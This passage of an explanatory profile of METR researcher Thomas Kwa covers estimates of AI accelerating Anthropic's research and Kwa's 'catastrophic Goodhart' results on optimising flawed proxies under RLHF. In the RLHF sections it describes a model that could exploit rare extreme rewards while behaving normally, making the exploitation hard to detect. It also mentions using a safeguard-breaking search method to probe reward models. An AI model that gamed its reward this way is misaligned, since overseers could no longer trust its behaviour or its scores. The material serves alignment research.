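- **Verbosity.** AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure by a middle value of 1.83 brings the uplift down to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubted that verbosity explained most of the increase, because code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level after AI was already writing most of it.
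- **Barely useful code.** People now build things they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR included redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.
- **Misallocated time.** The calculation assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most helps research, but some may write more code because it has become more fun. People can also misjudge what helps them: developers in the same METR trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

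Kwa said that others at METR disagreed with his modeling and his conclusion. Rush found an uplift of 2 plausible, but objected to how much Kwa had changed his mind because of a single metric. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times and Kwa's argument fails. The simple formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6.

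Surveys don't settle the disagreement. In May, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed the value of their work. The median answers were between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question, and METR saw reasons to doubt even those figures. In March, Anthropic's staff had reported a median of 4x.

### From faster researchers to faster research

An uplift of 2.83 makes research less than 2.83 times as fast, because researchers also need computing power for experiments and AI tools don't give them more chips. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, in which the overall speedup is labor to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, the speedup is 2.83 to the power 0.55, or about 1.77.

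This may explain why Anthropic's estimate looked so much lower than Kwa's. In April the company had said that AI was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its progress. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling that pace would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5, which Kwa thought could happen within about a year. He didn't find the lower number reassuring, because Anthropic's computing power was also growing, and its research could become several times as fast before AI's contribution reached the company's twofold warning threshold.

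About four months later, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR published the finding on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report lists METR as its author, and Kwa left while the work was under way, so the findings are METR's and not his. METR staff spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

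The uncertainty is large. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions also cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so readers can't verify METR's statement that it saw nothing likely to stop further acceleration.

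METR's "about twice" and Kwa's 1.77 measure different things. Kwa used code output to estimate how much more research Anthropic's staff could do, while METR measured how fast the models were improving. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, and AI tools don't directly speed up that part of the progress. So for total progress to double, progress from better software has to more than double. With Kwa's February inputs, it would have to be about 2.6 times as fast.

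In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used the software speedup to estimate how much AI speeds up researchers' labor. She assumed that labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so the labor speedup must be roughly the square of the software speedup, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9. She raised this to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, but called the figure very uncertain. If the true acceleration is only 1.4, and all of it is due to AI, the same squaring gives about 2.7, close to Kwa's July estimate.

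In the February model, multiplying labor tenfold requires 90% automation, which would happen only at the start of 2029 by the rough calculation above. If Cotra is right, Anthropic is already more than two years ahead of that schedule. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also concluded that full automation was closer, and that AI was approaching it faster, than he had thought.

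## When does optimising a flawed measure go wrong?

Time horizons, code counts and staff surveys all stand in for something harder to measure. Before he joined METR, Kwa studied what happens when people optimise a stand-in as though it were the real goal. Goodhart's law is the warning that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Kwa and Drake Thomas wanted to know when optimising a flawed measure still helps and when it achieves nothing. They concluded in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a LessWrong post from May 2023, that it depends on how common extreme errors are.

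### Selecting for a high score

Thomas and Kwa wrote the measured score, or proxy, as

U = V + X

where V is the true value of an outcome and X is the error in measuring it. They assumed that V and X are independent, so knowing how good an outcome is gives no hint of how large its error is. They modelled optimisation as keeping only the outcomes that score above a threshold t, and then raising t. One of their examples was using an AI to write plans for alignment research. V is how good a plan really is, X is the mistake in a human's rating of it, and the optimiser keeps only the top-rated plans.

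If V and X both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero, the expected true value of an outcome that scores u is

E[V | U = u] = u × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

where σ_V² and σ_X² are the variances of value and error. With a variance of 1 for value and 4 for error, a score of 20 means 4 points of value and 16 points of error on average, and a score of 40 means 8 points of value. The measure is inefficient, but optimising it harder always helps.

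Thomas and Kwa warned that the normal distribution is a misleading default because its extremes are so rare. A standard normal error is more than 10^16 times as likely to exceed 5 as to exceed 10. So if true value plus error must exceed 10, an outcome with 5 points of true value is far more likely to pass than one with none, and selection favours true value.

Now suppose the chance of an error above x falls only as 1/x². An error is then about 1% more likely to exceed 995 than to exceed 1,000, so five points of true value hardly improve an outcome's chance of passing a threshold of 1,000. Nearly every outcome that passes does so because of a huge error. In an example that Thomas and Kwa plotted, expected true value rose at first as the threshold went up, then fell back towards its average. They called this "catastrophic Goodhart" because, in the limit, selecting is no better than not selecting.

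They proved two results about that limit. Expected value falls back to its ordinary average if three conditions hold:

- V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The sum of two independent errors is then about twice as likely as a single error to exceed a very high level, because a huge total almost always comes from one huge error.
- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor. In symbols, t^p × Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) goes to zero for some p greater than 1.

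Expected value instead grows without limit if Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) goes to zero, as it does for normal errors, and V has a finite average but no upper bound. This holds whether V's tail is heavy or light. If both tails are heavy but value has the heavier one, the first result applies with V and X swapped, so selection produces value with only average error.

The dividing line is an exponential tail, where each extra point of error is rarer by the same factor, and neither result covers this case. For example, if V is standard normal and X is exponential with an average of 1, expected value rises and levels off at 1.

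### Learning from human feedback

Selecting from a set of outcomes is only a rough model of how developers train AI. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extended the analysis to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of making a language model behave as people want. Developers collect human judgments of the model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

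The reward model always has some error, and it is likely to be most reliable on outputs like those it learned from. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for departing from the starting model's behaviour. They measure the departure by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the trained model's probability of producing output x, Q(x) is the starting model's, and the sum runs over all outputs. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the trained model often produces things that the starting model almost never did. Training then aims for the highest value of

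average reward − λ × KL

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail completely. If the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any level of reward and any KL divergence above zero, some possible model gets more than that reward with less than that divergence. If true value is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can change it only by a tiny amount. When both conditions hold, a model can score as highly as you like while being no more useful than the starting model. This part of the argument doesn't need value and error to be independent.

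The reason is that KL divergence charges little for making a rare event somewhat less rare. Moving a small fraction α of a model's outputs to ones that originally had probability q costs about α × log(α/q). The table applies this formula to outputs with extreme scores, taking the ordinary score as roughly zero:

| Tail of the reward | Extreme score | Its original chance | Share of outputs moved there | Gain in average reward | KL cost |
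| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy | 1 million | 1 in 10^12 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Heavy | 1 billion | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 0.00003 |
| Exponential | 1 million | e^(−1,000,000) | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With a heavy tail, aiming for ever higher and rarer scores keeps the gain at 1,000 while the penalty shrinks towards zero. With an exponential tail, the penalty is as large as the gain. With a normal tail, getting the same gain from scores of a million would incur a penalty of about 500 million.

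For light-tailed error that is independent of value, Kwa and colleagues proved the opposite result. As developers weaken the penalty, the true value of the best model under that penalty grows without limit, provided value itself is light-tailed and has no upper bound. (This really needs tails lighter than exponential. With the exponential tail in the table, one unit of KL buys one unit of reward, so when λ is below 1 more reward is always worth the cost and there is no best model.)

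The result for heavy tails shows that bad models with high scores exist, but not that training would produce them. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case true value might grow too. They were more worried about a common variant in which developers adjust the penalty to hold the divergence near a fixed target. Training can then raise the reward by making rare exploits more extreme, as long as it reduces divergence elsewhere, either by exploiting less often or by letting ordinary answers get worse. Worse ordinary answers lower the total reward less once exploits supply most of it.

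A model like this would also behave normally almost all the time. In an earlier post on the result, the authors wrote that it could be impossible to tell from the model's actions whether it was exploiting its reward. A commenter objected that training would have to encounter the extreme outputs first, and that rewards large enough to matter would be easy to spot as outliers. The authors called this a fair criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult", but they still worried about future training methods that might not let people inspect the rewards.

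### Testing real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then checked whether the reward models of the time had heavy tails. They tested two open ones, a small OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat.

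The small model's scores on random strings were roughly normally distributed, as were Starling's scores on the chatbot's texts. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier that could suggest a heavy tail. The authors gave more weight to the results on the chatbot's texts because developers start RLHF from a working chatbot, not from a generator of random text.

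Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the team also used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method built for finding strings that break a chatbot's safeguards, to search for inputs that Starling scored as highly as possible. The highest score they found was only about 2.2, and Llama's probability of producing that input was around e^(−1,340). A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the original chatbot, and its average reward would be less than 0.03 higher. A model with the same KL divergence could instead draw every output from the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of the original chatbot's outputs.

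These results from 2024 are good evidence that the two models had light tails where the team looked. They don't rule out rare exploits, since the team could search only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. Light-tailed rewards also suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, although the team considered exceptions unlikely. The team expected heavy tails to be more common when rewards depend on real-world outcomes, such as financial returns.

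The simplest remedy is to cap the reward, as researchers often do when they train AI on Atari games. But a cap can introduce new errors. For example, a trading AI with capped rewards would get the same penalty for a huge loss as for an even larger one.

### Are the errors independent of value?

Critics of the 2023 post mostly accepted the mathematics but doubted that it described the usual way measures fail. One reviewer on LessWrong thought independence was implausible, because a proxy tends to work in ordinary situations and fail in unusual ones. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dummies. An expert can normally judge a research plan, but perhaps not one containing superhumanly clever manipulation. In both cases the optimiser finds large errors where true value is low, whatever the shape of the error's tail.

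The authors agreed in the comments that independence was a strong assumption. They said the proof had been "a huge pain" even with it, that errors are sometimes approximately independent, and that they expected similar results under weaker conditions. A natural candidate for such a result was that optimisation is safe if the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value.

They later found a counterexample. Let V be normal with variance 1, and let the error be normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The measure is then perfect for the best outcomes. But a very high score is far more likely to come from a large error than from enormous value, and large errors occur only when V is at most 1. Selection therefore never pushes expected value above 1, whereas with the same error at every level of V, expected value would grow without limit. The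 2024 paper gives the limit in the counterexample as 0. It is actually 1, because selection still favours the top of the range from −1 to 1, but this doesn't change the conclusion. Making the measure more accurate for good outcomes has made optimisation much less useful.

Experimental evidence also supported the critics' view. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising small reward models too hard made true quality fall. Light-tailed, independent errors can't cause this, and Kwa and colleagues had found only light tails in open reward models. They thought the most likely explanation was that errors depend on value, though they noted that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails. One of the 2023 study's researchers had already told Kwa he thought independent noise was unlikely to be the main cause.

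The objection seems right about the reward models tested so far. The theorems still show that a KL penalty gives no general guarantee, and that its success in practice must partly depend on something else. After the 2024 work, one author wrote in the comments that the independence assumption was unrealistic and that there was no obvious way to weaken it. He expected real errors to be heavy-tailed anyway, and thought the result would depend mostly on how good or bad the most overrated outcomes were.

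Another commenter objected to the word "catastrophic", since the theorems assume independent errors, and selection then can't make expected value worse than the average you started with. The authors replied that they had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning term for a model losing an old skill while it learns a new one. They thought the case where optimisation does harm was more important overall, but other researchers had already formalised it.

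Research in 2025 moved away from the independence assumption. *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law*, a workshop paper by Majka and El-Mhamdi at the machine learning conference ICML, formalised Goodhart's law without assuming independence or a particular training method. Cassidy Laidlaw's paper at ICLR, another machine learning conference, proved a limit on the gap between proxy and true reward. The proof assumes the two are correlated under the starting model, and it replaces KL with chi-squared divergence, which penalises making rare outputs common much more heavily. The heavy-tailed shift in the first row of the table has a KL divergence of 0.02 but a chi-squared divergence of about a million. But such a strict penalty keeps the trained model close to the starting one, so it helps mainly when the starting model is already capable.

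### Kwa's views on alignment research and AI risk

Kwa wrote *Eight beliefs I have about technical alignment research*, one of his short "quick takes" on LessWrong, between July 2023 and May 2024. He thought conceptual work on ideas such as "agency" and "optimization" was "mostly intractable at the moment", and expected most progress to come from simple techniques that could be published in top journals. He also thought people should feel worse about a basic science programme the longer it went without an application.

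His main scenario for success relied on corrigibility, which broadly means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. He expected researchers to achieve it by giving AIs cognitive properties that would be difficult, but not impossible, to maintain as the AIs became more capable. Corrigibility and human oversight would together be enough to get useful intellectual work out of a very capable AI. He was sceptical of plans that try to solve alignment from start to finish, partly because researchers would have to adapt to discoveries they hadn't made yet.

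In the same list, Kwa wrote that the arguments for AIs being pushed towards catastrophic behaviour rest on rather strong assumptions, and that it wasn't clear whether the arguments succeed. He still took the danger seriously, and after ICML in July 2024 he wrote that most of the danger from AI comes from goal-directed agents and instrumental convergence, the tendency for the same things, such as power and resources, to be useful for very different goals. He thought there was little research on this because good agents didn't exist yet, and expected them to be good enough to study within one to three years.

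In another quick take, from before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, he argued that *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. Suppose your probability of an AI catastrophe starts at p and moves up or down in steps of size s until it reaches 0 or 1. If the steps are unpredictable, as they should be for someone who already uses all the available evidence, the expected number of steps is

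p × (1 − p) / s²

With a starting point of 50% and steps of one percentage point, that is 2,500 steps, or nearly five a week over ten years. Kwa expected fewer in practice, because a few big events would account for much of the change. He claimed that an ideal market's estimate should move by 1% in perhaps half of all weeks.

A commenter named Lawrence pointed out that the result depends on how evidence arrives. If the only evidence is whether a catastrophe has happened yet, and the 50% risk is spread evenly over ten years, a typical week changes the estimate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Kwa replied that useful evidence about AI arrives much more steadily, and compared it to the stock market, which often moves by 1% in a week despite occasional crashes. The two agreed that frequent small changes can be rational, but advised against trying to make them, because fixating on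 each piece of news is a poor way to forecast.
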